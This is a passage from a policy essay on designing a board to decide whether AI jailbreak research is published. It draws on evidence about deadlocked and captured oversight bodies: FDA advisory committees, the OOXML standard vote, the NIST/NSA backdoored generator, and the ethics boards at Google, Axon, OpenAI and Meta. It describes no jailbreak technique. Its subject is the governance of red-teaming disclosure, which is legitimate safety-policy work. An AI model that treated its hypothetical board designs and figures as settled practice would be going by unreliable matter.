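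An expiry date might resolve the stalemate in this example. If private warnings expired after one quarter unless both delegates renewed them, the consumer delegate could accept them without giving her colleague a veto over public warnings. A board can put an expiry date on a policy or a restriction, but not on a publication.

### When nobody wins, the default does

The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces the rules on money in federal elections, shows how a tie can favour the side that opposes action. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Opening an investigation takes four votes, so three commissioners can block one when all six vote. If three Democrats vote to investigate a campaign and three Republicans vote against, there is no investigation, just as if all six had voted against.

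The arrangement keeps either party from using the commission against its opponents, but it also lets some violations go unpunished. Empty seats have the same effect as ties. In 2025, departures left the commission with fewer than four members, so it could not have opened an investigation even if everyone remaining had agreed.

A release board with six seats and the same four-vote rule would have to decide whether a tie means release or withholding. In a close case, where each member is independently as likely to vote for release as against it, the board splits 3–3 about 31% of the time. It releases 34% of such findings if ties mean withholding and 66% if ties mean release.

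When a deadlocked board withholds research by default, opponents of release have little reason to bargain. They can refuse every compromise, including redaction and controlled access, and still get what they want. The board will then withhold too much, as it would under a unanimity rule, and few people will notice. Withholding also protects the public less as time passes, because someone else may publish the same jailbreak while the board argues.

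If research is released by default after a deadline, supporters of release can win by asking for another expert or another draft of the file until the deadline passes. OpenAI's proposal for government testing, under which a developer could go ahead if the testing center missed its deadline, would give developers a similar reason to stall. Mistakes under this default would also be harder to correct, since publication is irreversible. That favours withholding by default for a short period, though not indefinitely.

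A middle default, such as warning the affected developers privately, would at least get repairs started, but it isn't neutral. In the example of the two delegates, the developers' delegate would get his favourite policy whenever the board failed to agree, so he would veto every public warning.

If the board is only advisory, a tie leaves the decision with whoever asked for advice. An AI company that receives a 3–3 split can do what it had already planned and truthfully say that the board did not object.

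## How do interested parties capture a board?

A company that expects to lose a board's vote can try to change the board. This is one form of capture, in which a party steers a body meant to oversee or balance it. An interested party can choose the board's members, fund it, supply its information, outlast unpaid members, or let members hope for jobs later. Much of the best evidence comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs, because they vote in public and researchers can trace many of the payments to their members.

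### Choosing the members

In 2007 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt its Office document format, Office Open XML, as a standard. Countries vote on such proposals through their national standards bodies, which have their own committees. According to EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007), many of Microsoft's partner companies joined the Swiss committee shortly before the decision, and Switzerland voted in favour. Critics also accused Microsoft of influencing committees in Sweden, Germany, Portugal, the Netherlands and the United States. EDRi is a network of digital-rights groups, one of which was among the Swiss complainants, so its account is partisan.

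Something similar happened at the international level. In *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who blogs about standards, describes how countries joined ISO's committee on document formats as observers, then in many cases upgraded to full membership in the last weeks and days before the vote. Full members' votes counted for more, because a proposal needed two-thirds of them to pass, as well as no more than a quarter of all votes against. Suppose 30 full members vote 18–12 in favour, which is only 60%. If six observers who support the proposal upgrade in time, the vote becomes 24–12, which is exactly two-thirds.

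The new members did not win Microsoft the first ballot, in September 2007, and the national bodies sent in 3,500 comments. After a meeting in February 2008, countries had 30 days to change their votes (ISO, 2008), and the format won approval. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the newcomers and how much to the changes agreed at the meeting. Members recruited for one decision may also have no interest in the next. eWeek reported that the new full members had taken part in none of the committee's later votes, and Updegrove wrote that its work was grinding to a halt.

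An official who appoints the whole board can capture it without recruiting any existing members. In the United States, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appoints the members of the federal committee on vaccines, and a judge blocked his appointees from serving. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports the government's complaint that the committee could not meet because the courts might block any new appointees too. At the appeal hearing on 6 October 2026, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A court may be able to stop an official from packing a board, but that can leave the public with no working board.

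The FDA can also choose many of its advisers for a single meeting, a power an agency could use to pick people who agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted 1,315 participants at 88 meetings, half of them temporary. The FDA's eventual decision matched the temporary members' recommendation in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' in 80.7%. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it is not good evidence that the FDA was packing its committees.

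### Paying the members

Whoever funds a board can threaten its budget. AI companies would probably fund the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so they could pressure it this way. However, the best evidence about money's influence concerns payments to individual board members.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. If 60% of members without ties voted for the sponsor, then about 69% of members with exclusive ties and 88% of those on its advisory boards would do so.

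Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, a difference that could easily be chance). The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it alone were also associated with favourable votes. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

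These results don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may invite specialists who already like their drugs. Such a specialist would probably vote the same way even after giving the money back. The finding about competitors may not carry over to AI. A drug company's rivals gain when the FDA rejects its drug, but if a jailbreak works on every AI developer's models, all the developers may want more time before the public hears of it. A researcher paid by four of them could therefore be more biased than one paid by a single company.

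Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. Peter Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, led a study of 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. Pink Sheet reports that it found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes, and that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed any outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that conflicted members had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant tendency to vote against it under a broader one.

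Even a weak average effect can matter in a close vote. In 2005 an FDA committee considered two painkillers that had been linked to heart attacks, and voted 17–13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17–15 to let Vioxx return. Ten of the advisers had ties to drug companies, and they voted 9–1 in favor of each drug. Without their votes, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, the committee would have decided 12–8 against Bextra and 14–8 against Vioxx.

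### Supplying the information

Honest board members can still make a bad decision if they rely on an interested party for their information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, writes encryption standards that governments and companies use. In 2006 it adopted a standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* says that NIST ignored security concerns about the generator because it lacked expertise in some areas and trusted the NSA too much. In 2013 news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents alleged that the NSA had planted a back door in the generator.

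NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and they consulted seven experts from universities, companies and a standards organisation. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), found several procedural weaknesses. It advised NIST to hire more technical staff, and said that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to assess and reject it. The experts also thought NIST should have paid more attention to outside critics, according to Threatpost. They examined only NIST's conduct, so they could not determine what the NSA had intended.

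NIST removed the generator from a revised draft in April 2014, about eight years after adopting it. According to NIST (2015), the agency also put another $6 million into its work on cryptography, created an appeals process, and promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. The appeals process covered only complaints that NIST had not followed its procedures, so someone who was right about the generator's weakness could still have lost an appeal.

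A release board would be in NIST's position if a developer said that fixing a jailbreak would take six months and nobody on the board could check that claim. Osterholm had a similar complaint about the experts at the bird flu meeting.

Sometimes the overseer and the company prepare the information together. In 2020 the FDA and the drug company Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the committee reviewing aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, Lurie (2024) says that congressional investigators later found that the FDA had also given Biogen draft text of the agency's own review. He objects that committee meetings exist partly because the agency and the company may interpret the data differently. The committee voted against the drug anyway, but its advice was not binding, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021.

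### Outlasting unpaid members

A company can pay staff to read every draft and attend every meeting, while a volunteer from a charity has to fit the work around a job. A board could therefore drift towards the company's view without any change in its official membership. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

The document-format dispute at least shows how heavy the work can be. The February 2008 meeting had five days for just over 1,000 issues, which is less than two and a half minutes each at eight hours a day. The delegates discussed the issues that countries considered most important, but someone with paid colleagues could prepare for far more of them than a volunteer could. Long projects also put people with little time at a disadvantage. When CEN and CENELEC handed their most delayed AI drafts to a few active experts, people who had dropped out for lack of time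 presumably lost influence.

### Offering later jobs

A company can also reward members after they vote. An investigation by Science (2018) traced payments to 107 doctors who advised on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them each received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and 26 of those 40 received more than $100,000. The FDA asked advisers about prospective employers, but not about other payments they expected.

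The payments don't show that anyone sold a vote, because drug companies want to work with leading heart specialists however they voted. A fair test would compare what companies later paid members who voted for a drug with what they paid members who voted against it. But a member can be influenced without any agreement. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who studies conflicts of interest, told *Science* that it was in advisers' interest "to play nice with these companies". Someone on a release board who hoped to work at a leading AI laboratory would have the same reason to avoid offending it.

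### Can the public's delegates be captured too?

Reserving seats for civil society and government doesn't prevent capture, because their delegates also have funders or superiors. FDA drug committees normally include a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter, also known as Pham-Kanter, and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers assumed that a group had no such donors if they found none.

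Researchers know little about how consumer representatives vote. Kanter and Mankowitz leave open whether these ties affect decisions. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not separate the votes of non-experts. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that links with advocacy groups influenced votes more clearly than financial interests did, sometimes for approval and sometimes against.

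The closest other evidence comes from FDA panels on medical devices. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that members who were neither doctors nor statisticians had 2.4 times the doctors' odds of voting against approval. But these members were specialists such as engineers and bioethicists, so the result is better evidence about mixing professions than about adding consumers.

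Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* reports that 82% of the members of the public who spoke at these meetings favoured approving the drug under review, and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, usually funding from a drug company. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug, but most of the others supported it too, perhaps because the people who travel to a hearing are often patients who want a treatment. In 2015, many who spoke for Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women, had taken money from its maker or belonged to groups in a coalition campaigning for it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*.

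Government delegates may have a different motive. An intelligence agency with a seat on a release board might want to keep a jailbreak private in order to use it. The random-number generator case is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Which remedies work?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, where the member sits out the decision. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counted 496 invitations and 15 recusals for 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The FDA granted one waiver, which lets a member with a financial conflict take part when the agency needs the member's expertise or considers the interest too small to matter.

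Strict recusal rules can backfire. A 2007 law limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers for committee members, with the aim of reducing bias in companies' favour. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval went up. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the result is a reason not to assume that a board without conflicts will be tougher on industry.

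Recusal also depends on members reporting their interests honestly and on officials judging them consistently. *Science* looked at the 17 advisers who later received the highest payments and found that 11 had acknowledged, in medical journals, support from competing companies around the time of their FDA service. The FDA had not publicly noted any of this support. As of March 2026, the agency still hadn't published its criteria for what counts as a financial conflict, more than 13 years after Congress required it to. It also rarely explains recusals. Lurie thinks this makes the system look worse than it is, because the public hears about the conflicts the FDA allows but not those it screens out.

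Independent funding removes only one means of putting pressure on a board. NIST was publicly funded in 2006 but still depended on the NSA's expertise. A company can also fund a board through a trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, which makes it harder for the company to punish a single decision by cutting the board's budget. There seems to be no study of whether such arrangements change how boards decide.

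Fixed terms should let members vote without worrying about reappointment, but only if nobody can dismiss them early. FDA committee members serve for up to four years, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove them sooner. Some evidence suggests that experience makes members more willing to reject devices. On the device panels, each additional meeting a member had attended was associated with about 10% higher odds of voting against approval. But later meetings may have considered weaker devices, so this is only a modest argument for longer terms.

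Published votes have the best record, mainly because they let outsiders detect the other problems. Pham-Kanter could not have done her study without them. Lurie argues that a yes-or-no vote makes a committee answer the same question as the agency, so the public can see when the agency ignores the committee's advice. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. But companies can also use published votes to see whom to reward. A secret ballot would prevent this, but outsiders could then no longer check whether members with ties to a developer voted differently. A release board could at least publish its members' votes without publishing a jailbreak under review.

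These rules don't help if officials can bypass the board. The number of FDA committees asked to vote fell between 2010 and 2021. The agency has also started convening "expert panels", which its officials told GAO are not subject to the federal law on advisory committees. Click2Houston criticized these panels in an article titled *FDA's new expert panels are rife with financial conflicts and fringe views*.

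### When the experts work for the developers

Regulators and companies often want advice from the same few specialists. McComas et al. (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call this the "shared pool" dilemma. Many of the FDA advisers they surveyed were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts. The problem is worse in some fields. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA's cancer-drug committee needed 24 conflict-of-interest waivers, while nine other drug committees needed none.

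In medicine, a determined agency can find experts with few ties to industry. *Science* looked at the 107 doctors and 11 government scientists from the same panels, and found that 47 of the 118 took less than $800 from drug companies after their service. Finding such experts is harder in frontier AI because the most capable models are often unreleased, so the people who know them best are the developers' employees and a few outside evaluators who work on the developers' terms. Some former employees still own shares, the kind of exclusive tie that was associated with favourable votes in Pham-Kanter's study.

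A board that refused anyone funded by a developer might therefore resemble NIST in 2006, formally independent but unable to judge what insiders told it. As a compromise, the FDA's drug committees have let an industry representative speak but not vote. In April 2025, however, the commissioner announced that the agency would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed. A release board could likewise let a developer's engineers speak but not vote. It would still need some voting members, or its own staff, who could tell when those engineers were wrong.

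## What became of outside boards at technology companies?

A company that wants outside oversight usually sets up the board itself, so it chooses the first members, pays them and decides what they see. Google, Axon and Meta all did this, and only Meta's board survives in roughly its original form. OpenAI's directors had more power because they legally controlled the company, but their most important decision, firing chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, was reversed within days.

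### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The members were to speak for themselves, not for their institutions, and to meet four times that year.

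One member declined the invitation within a week, according to Time. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, whom critics accused of hostility to gay and transgender people, immigrants and environmental protection. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* gives a dozen experts' explanations of what went wrong. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that Google had never published its criteria for choosing members. She also thought four meetings a year were too few to affect products that change so fast. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human-rights group, wanted the council to have the authority to reject projects and thought nobody with a record of discrimination should sit on it.

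Gregory's second condition is hard to combine with representing the public. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, thought Google had picked James for "viewpoint diversity" and had overlooked the people AI systems are most likely to harm. But a board that represented Americans would presumably include some prominent conservatives, and many of Google's employees might have objected to any of them. Published criteria would not have settled that argument, but Google could at least have defended the criteria as well as its choice of members.

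The council closed before it had advised on anything, so its failure is not evidence of how well such a board makes decisions. It failed because the company's own staff rejected it as illegitimate.

### Axon and the armed drones

Axon makes body cameras and the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that about 94% of American police agencies use. Its AI Ethics Board had 12 members in 2022, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) report in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, and that the board officially met twice a year.

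Axon's AI ethics board could only advise, but for several years the company often followed its advice. Axon kept facial recognition off its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists both decisions among the board's successes.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. It considered only the use members found most persuasive, replacing a gun when officers could not safely approach an armed person. It then designed a trial with the strongest safeguards it could think of. For example, the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and police would have to publish a report on every incident.

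Members also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce police violence, so Axon paid for a review of the research. Only three studies gave much evidence about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In one, Chicago officers who received Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not use their guns any less.

The board voted on whether the trial should go ahead only after designing it, and decided 8–4 against. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. Most of the eight didn't object to the safeguards themselves but doubted that about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality would follow them once the drone was on general sale. They also worried that competitors would sell similar drones without the safeguards.

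The Axon board's vote on the drone is one of the best-documented decisions by any board at a technology company. The members agreed on the safeguards before voting, which made clear that they disagreed mainly about the police and not about the drone's design. The vote resembles a release decision. A board can set strict terms for the first people who receive a deliberately flawed AI model, but it has much less control over anyone who gets a copy later.

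Less than three weeks after the vote, before the board had explained its reasons to Axon, chief executive Rick Smith announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools. He presented them as a response to the killing of 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had discussed this use briefly but had never evaluated it. Axon told members of the announcement shortly beforehand, and they pleaded with the company to wait. Nine of the 12 resigned on 6 June 2022. (Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at 11, but the members' own report gives 12.)

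The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had not done. But members can resign only once, and the effect did not last. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon was still exploring armed drones and had bought a company that makes military ones. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, and an Axon executive vice president led the council that replaced it. In December 2025 the Daily Herald carried a report that Axon was testing facial recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith called the test "early-stage field research". Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board when it persuaded Axon to give up the technology in 2019, objected that there had been too little public debate and testing.

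The members of Axon's ethics board had signed non-disclosure agreements, so their report on the drones could discuss only products Axon had already made public. If Smith had kept his plans for schools secret, the members could have resigned but could not have told anyone exactly why. Members of a release board would often be in that position, because they could hardly describe a jailbreak publicly to protest a decision about it.

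### OpenAI's five days in November

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the company's chief executive. Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the other directors. Employees revolted and investors put huge pressure on the board. Four days later Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

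An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, though people still dispute what happened. The dismissal was therefore not an attempt to stop a dangerous release. But it showed that a board's legal power may have little effect if the company's staff and investors refuse to accept its use.

Earlier that year, Schuett and colleagues had suggested that employees could strengthen a weak ethics board by threatening to leave if the company ignored it. At OpenAI, the employees sided with the chief executive against the board. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so whichever side they take has a good chance of winning, and a board can't assume the researchers will favour caution.

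Stopping one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees might tolerate it. OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee has the narrower power to stop a release. But its members know what happened to the directors who challenged Altman in 2023, and that could make them reluctant to overrule him.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans for an oversight board in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data and critics had blamed Facebook in part for the massacre of Rohingya people in Myanmar. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes its members as 20 experts from around the world with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds. None of them is a delegate for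 users, governments or advertisers, so the board is closer to an international expert panel than to a board whose members represent different sectors.

Meta pays the members indirectly. It gives money to a trust, which funds a separate company that has contracts with them. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta appoints the trustees, and the trustees appoint new members proposed by a committee of the board. Terms last three years, and members can serve three of them. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, emphasise that Meta could not fire them for decisions it disliked.

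The board has issued more than 200 binding rulings on whether particular posts stay up. It has also made more than 300 policy recommendations, which Meta has to answer in public but doesn't have to follow.

Kenji Yoshino, a board member and professor of constitutional law, discussed this record with Frazier and another law professor, Kate Klonick, in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026). He said that Meta had obeyed every binding ruling. The hardest test was a video of a speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, which the board considered an incitement to violence against his opponents. Meta removed the video even though board members feared that he would respond by banning Facebook or shutting down the country's internet.

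Yet Yoshino thinks the recommendations have mattered more, because many of the rulings merely corrected obvious mistakes. He credits the board with getting Meta to label manipulated media. Aswad and colleagues add that Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, and has created a procedure for handling wars, riots and other emergencies.

By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations, wholly or in part. That figure is hard to interpret. If 30 of 300 recommendations were expensive or difficult to adopt, Meta could reject all 30, along with 45 others, and still have adopted 75%. A partial adoption may also leave out the part that mattered, and Meta might have made some of the changes without being asked.

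There seems to be no independent count. Klonick, who studied the board's creation from inside the company, said that many outside groups that had been sceptical now value it, as do senior Meta employees who once opposed it. She says this is because the board does difficult thinking for Meta's policy staff. Her testimony is useful because she is outside the board, but a company may also come to like an overseer that asks for little it isn't willing to give. Others are much less impressed. A Harvard law journal published a critique titled *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*.

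The board is also slow. It has issued two hundred rulings in a little over five years, or about 40 a year, from millions of requests. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that a ruling can take months, though the board can choose to move faster. Klonick thinks critics make too much of the small number of cases. Like Yoshino, she points out that many of them are plain mistakes that Meta is happy to reverse, and she finds the board's recommendations surprisingly valuable. Her argument is a reasonable defence of the small number of rulings, but it doesn't justify the delay.

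### When Meta didn't ask

In January 2025 Meta announced, without input from its Oversight Board, that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relax some of its content rules. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others told the board's members to resign together because Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight".

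The members of Meta's Oversight Board stayed, and later criticised the changes and urged Meta to consider the possible harm. It is hard to say whether they chose better than Axon's members did. By staying, they kept their binding power over posts and could still see how the company worked, but they also continued to lend their names to a system that Meta could bypass on its largest decisions.

The board's funding has been less secure than the trust might suggest. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists commitments of $130 million when the board was launched, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might then stop paying. Meta promised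 in May 2026 to fund the board through 2028, but it had handed over only half of the reduced amount for 2028, according to Quartz (2026).

A trust protects money the company has already paid, but it can't make the company pay again, and the members know roughly when the money will run out. When the Oversight Board announced the new funding, it praised "Meta's leadership" in supporting independent scrutiny. That may have been ordinary courtesy, but the board also had a reason to please Meta, because its survival depended on negotiating for more money.

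### Why did one board last?

Meta's board may have lasted because Meta gave it binding power only over decisions with little effect on its business. Removing one post, even a prime minister's, hardly affects the company, whereas ending fact-checking affected the whole platform. Axon was similarly willing to give up facial recognition in 2019 but not the armed drone, which Smith had wanted for years. In a book published that year, he imagined one stopping a gunman at a daycare centre. An AI company that had to withhold its best model would lose far more than Meta loses by deleting a post, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that an AI company would obey a release board.

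Every board that began work depended on its company for information. OpenAI's directors complained that their chief executive was not candid enough, and Axon's members heard about the plan for schools too late to examine it. Yoshino says that Meta's board has only "a keyhole" into the company, though no other outsider has as much. A binding vote on releases would be worth little if the company could choose which test results the board saw.

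Pay may have affected who resigned. An Axon member who attended both of the year's meetings earned $15,000, while members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Resigning on principle is easier when the pay is lower. But Axon's members also had a clearer grievance, because the company had promised to consult them before making such an announcement.

Google's employees got its council shut down even though they had no seats on it, and OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision. A release board might therefore need the trust of the researchers whose work it judges as much as it needs the public's trust. Giving those researchers more influence over who sits on the board could earn their trust, but it would also make the board less independent of them.

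### Should AI companies copy Meta's board?

Oversight Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) wrote *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* in response to Dario Amodei's call for both legislation and stronger self-governance. They agree that laws are necessary but expect them to lag behind the technology, and they want AI companies to set up independent bodies in the meantime.

Such a body would have members from many regions and cultures, make some binding decisions, and publish its decisions and reasons. It would judge the company by a standard the company could not change for its own convenience, as Meta's board applies international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos add that its funding should be irrevocable, and that members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing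 agreement is not public and whose trustees serve one-year terms.

Other members have made similar appeals, including in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) and *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026). The board itself addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). The members have first-hand experience of this kind of oversight, but they also have a stake in it. Meta may stop paying them, and the board has been trying to work with AI companies, which Meta has so far not allowed.

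Meta's board doesn't meet all the conditions its own members set, because Meta can stop funding it after 2028. Yoshino admits that a board starting today should take money from several companies. He tried to recruit other companies but failed. He thinks they saw the board as controlled by Meta and didn't want a competitor to get the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free, and some told him they did. Other platforms gave Klonick a simpler reason, that their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino fears that AI companies won't create anything comparable until they have a crisis of their own.

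Another worry is that a private board weakens the case for regulation by making a company look accountable. Yoshino has seen no evidence of this and points out that the European Union passed its Digital Services Act anyway, though the law might have been stricter without the board. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". An article in Just Security treats oversight boards as one layer among several, alongside civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users.

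Frazier made the more practical objection that most people can recognise a post that urges others to kill themselves, but few have the knowledge and time to judge a major decision about AI. Hiring technical staff would help a release board with this problem.

A harder difference to overcome is that content rulings are usually reversible and public. If Meta's board wrongly orders the removal of a post, Meta can restore it, and anyone who reads the ruling can explain why it was wrong. Publishing a jailbreak is irreversible, and a release board would have to keep some of its reasons secret, so outsiders would find it harder to learn from its decisions or to notice if it was favouring a company.

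The difference is one of degree, since a post can do lasting harm before anyone removes it. Aswad and colleagues criticise Meta for leaving up rule-breaking posts by some high-profile users for days during an extra review, because that is when such posts spread fastest. A ruling months later can guide future cases but can't undo that harm. A release board could not rely on a few slow, precedent-setting rulings either, because each team with a new jailbreak would need its own answer quickly.

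Human-rights law would also help a release board less. It contains principles for deciding when a restriction on speech is proportionate, but it doesn't specify what probability of misuse is acceptable in return for faster repairs. Members would still have to agree on how much worse it is to release research wrongly than to withhold it wrongly.

The advisory half of the model would be easier to copy. A board could openly debate how much time developers should get to fix a jailbreak before its finder publishes it, without revealing any particular jailbreak, and developers could be required to reply in public. Yoshino believes advisory work has changed Meta more than the binding rulings, although it did not stop the company from abandoning fact-checking without consulting its Oversight Board.

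## How should a board for AI safety research be built?

Researchers have published several designs for boards that would review AI research, but they disagree about who should sit on such a board and what it should judge. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mixed board to consider outside researchers' requests for access to a company's model. At least three members, one of them from the company, would review each request. The company would make the final decision, but the wider community would know if it did not follow the board's advice. Liang and colleagues hoped that shared norms would develop from many such decisions.

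Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, would give each AI company a board of its own employees to review papers as well as models. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie proposes a small committee for each decision to restrict research. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a confidential panel at the NeurIPS conference to check whether secret evidence supports a published claim that a model is safe. Schuett and colleagues list the choices a company faces when it sets up a board, without recommending one design.

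| Design | Members | What they judge | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Universities, industry and civil society, including the developer | Requests for access to a model | The developer |
| Wasil and colleagues | The company's safety, governance and security staff | Papers and models the company wants to share | Each company chooses |
| Navaie | The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert | Requests to restrict research material | The committee, subject to appeal |
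| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Five to seven academics, government AI institute staff and independent evaluators | Evidence behind a safety claim | The conference organisers |

Only the board that Wasil and colleagues propose would routinely see a jailbreak paper before publication, and only if the company's own staff had written it. Navaie's committee meets when a team wants to withhold something, so it could stop a company from hiding embarrassing results behind a vague claim of danger. But the committee offers no protection against the unilateralist's curse, because a team that wrongly thought its jailbreak was harmless wouldn't ask to restrict it. A board for safety research would have to see findings whether or not their authors consider them dangerous.

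### Who sits on the board?

Decisions about releasing jailbreaks depend on how models fail, how quickly developers can repair them, who would misuse the prompts and what would happen to the victims. Company staff know most about models and repairs, but Wasil and colleagues admit that an employee might expect retaliation for advising against a paper that company leaders wanted to publish. Their board would also weigh the company's commercial interests, which is a problem if the paper describes a weakness in the company's own product.

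Vishwarupe and colleagues exclude academics who have received money from a leading AI developer in the past 24 months. Company researchers could advise on a case without voting, as industry representatives have done on the FDA's drug committees. Navaie's committee protects less against conflicts of interest because the lead researcher is a member, and the committee can have as few as three members.

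A board of nine might have four members who understand AI models and computer security, three who know about misuse, such as a fraud investigator, and two lay members. The hidden-profile experiments support choosing people who know things the others don't. With two lay members, the rest of the board is less likely to treat either as a token. Schuett and colleagues think that a separate committee should often choose the first members and that the board should then choose their successors. A board that picks its own members may increasingly choose people like those already on it, so its charter should fix the number of seats for each kind of member.

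### Who screens the cases?

Suppose the board receives 400 submissions a year from many organisations. If all nine members spent ten hours on each, they would need 36,000 hours, which is about two full-time jobs per member. If screeners send only 5% of submissions to the full board, the work comes to

400 × 0.05 × 9 × 10 = 1,800 hours,

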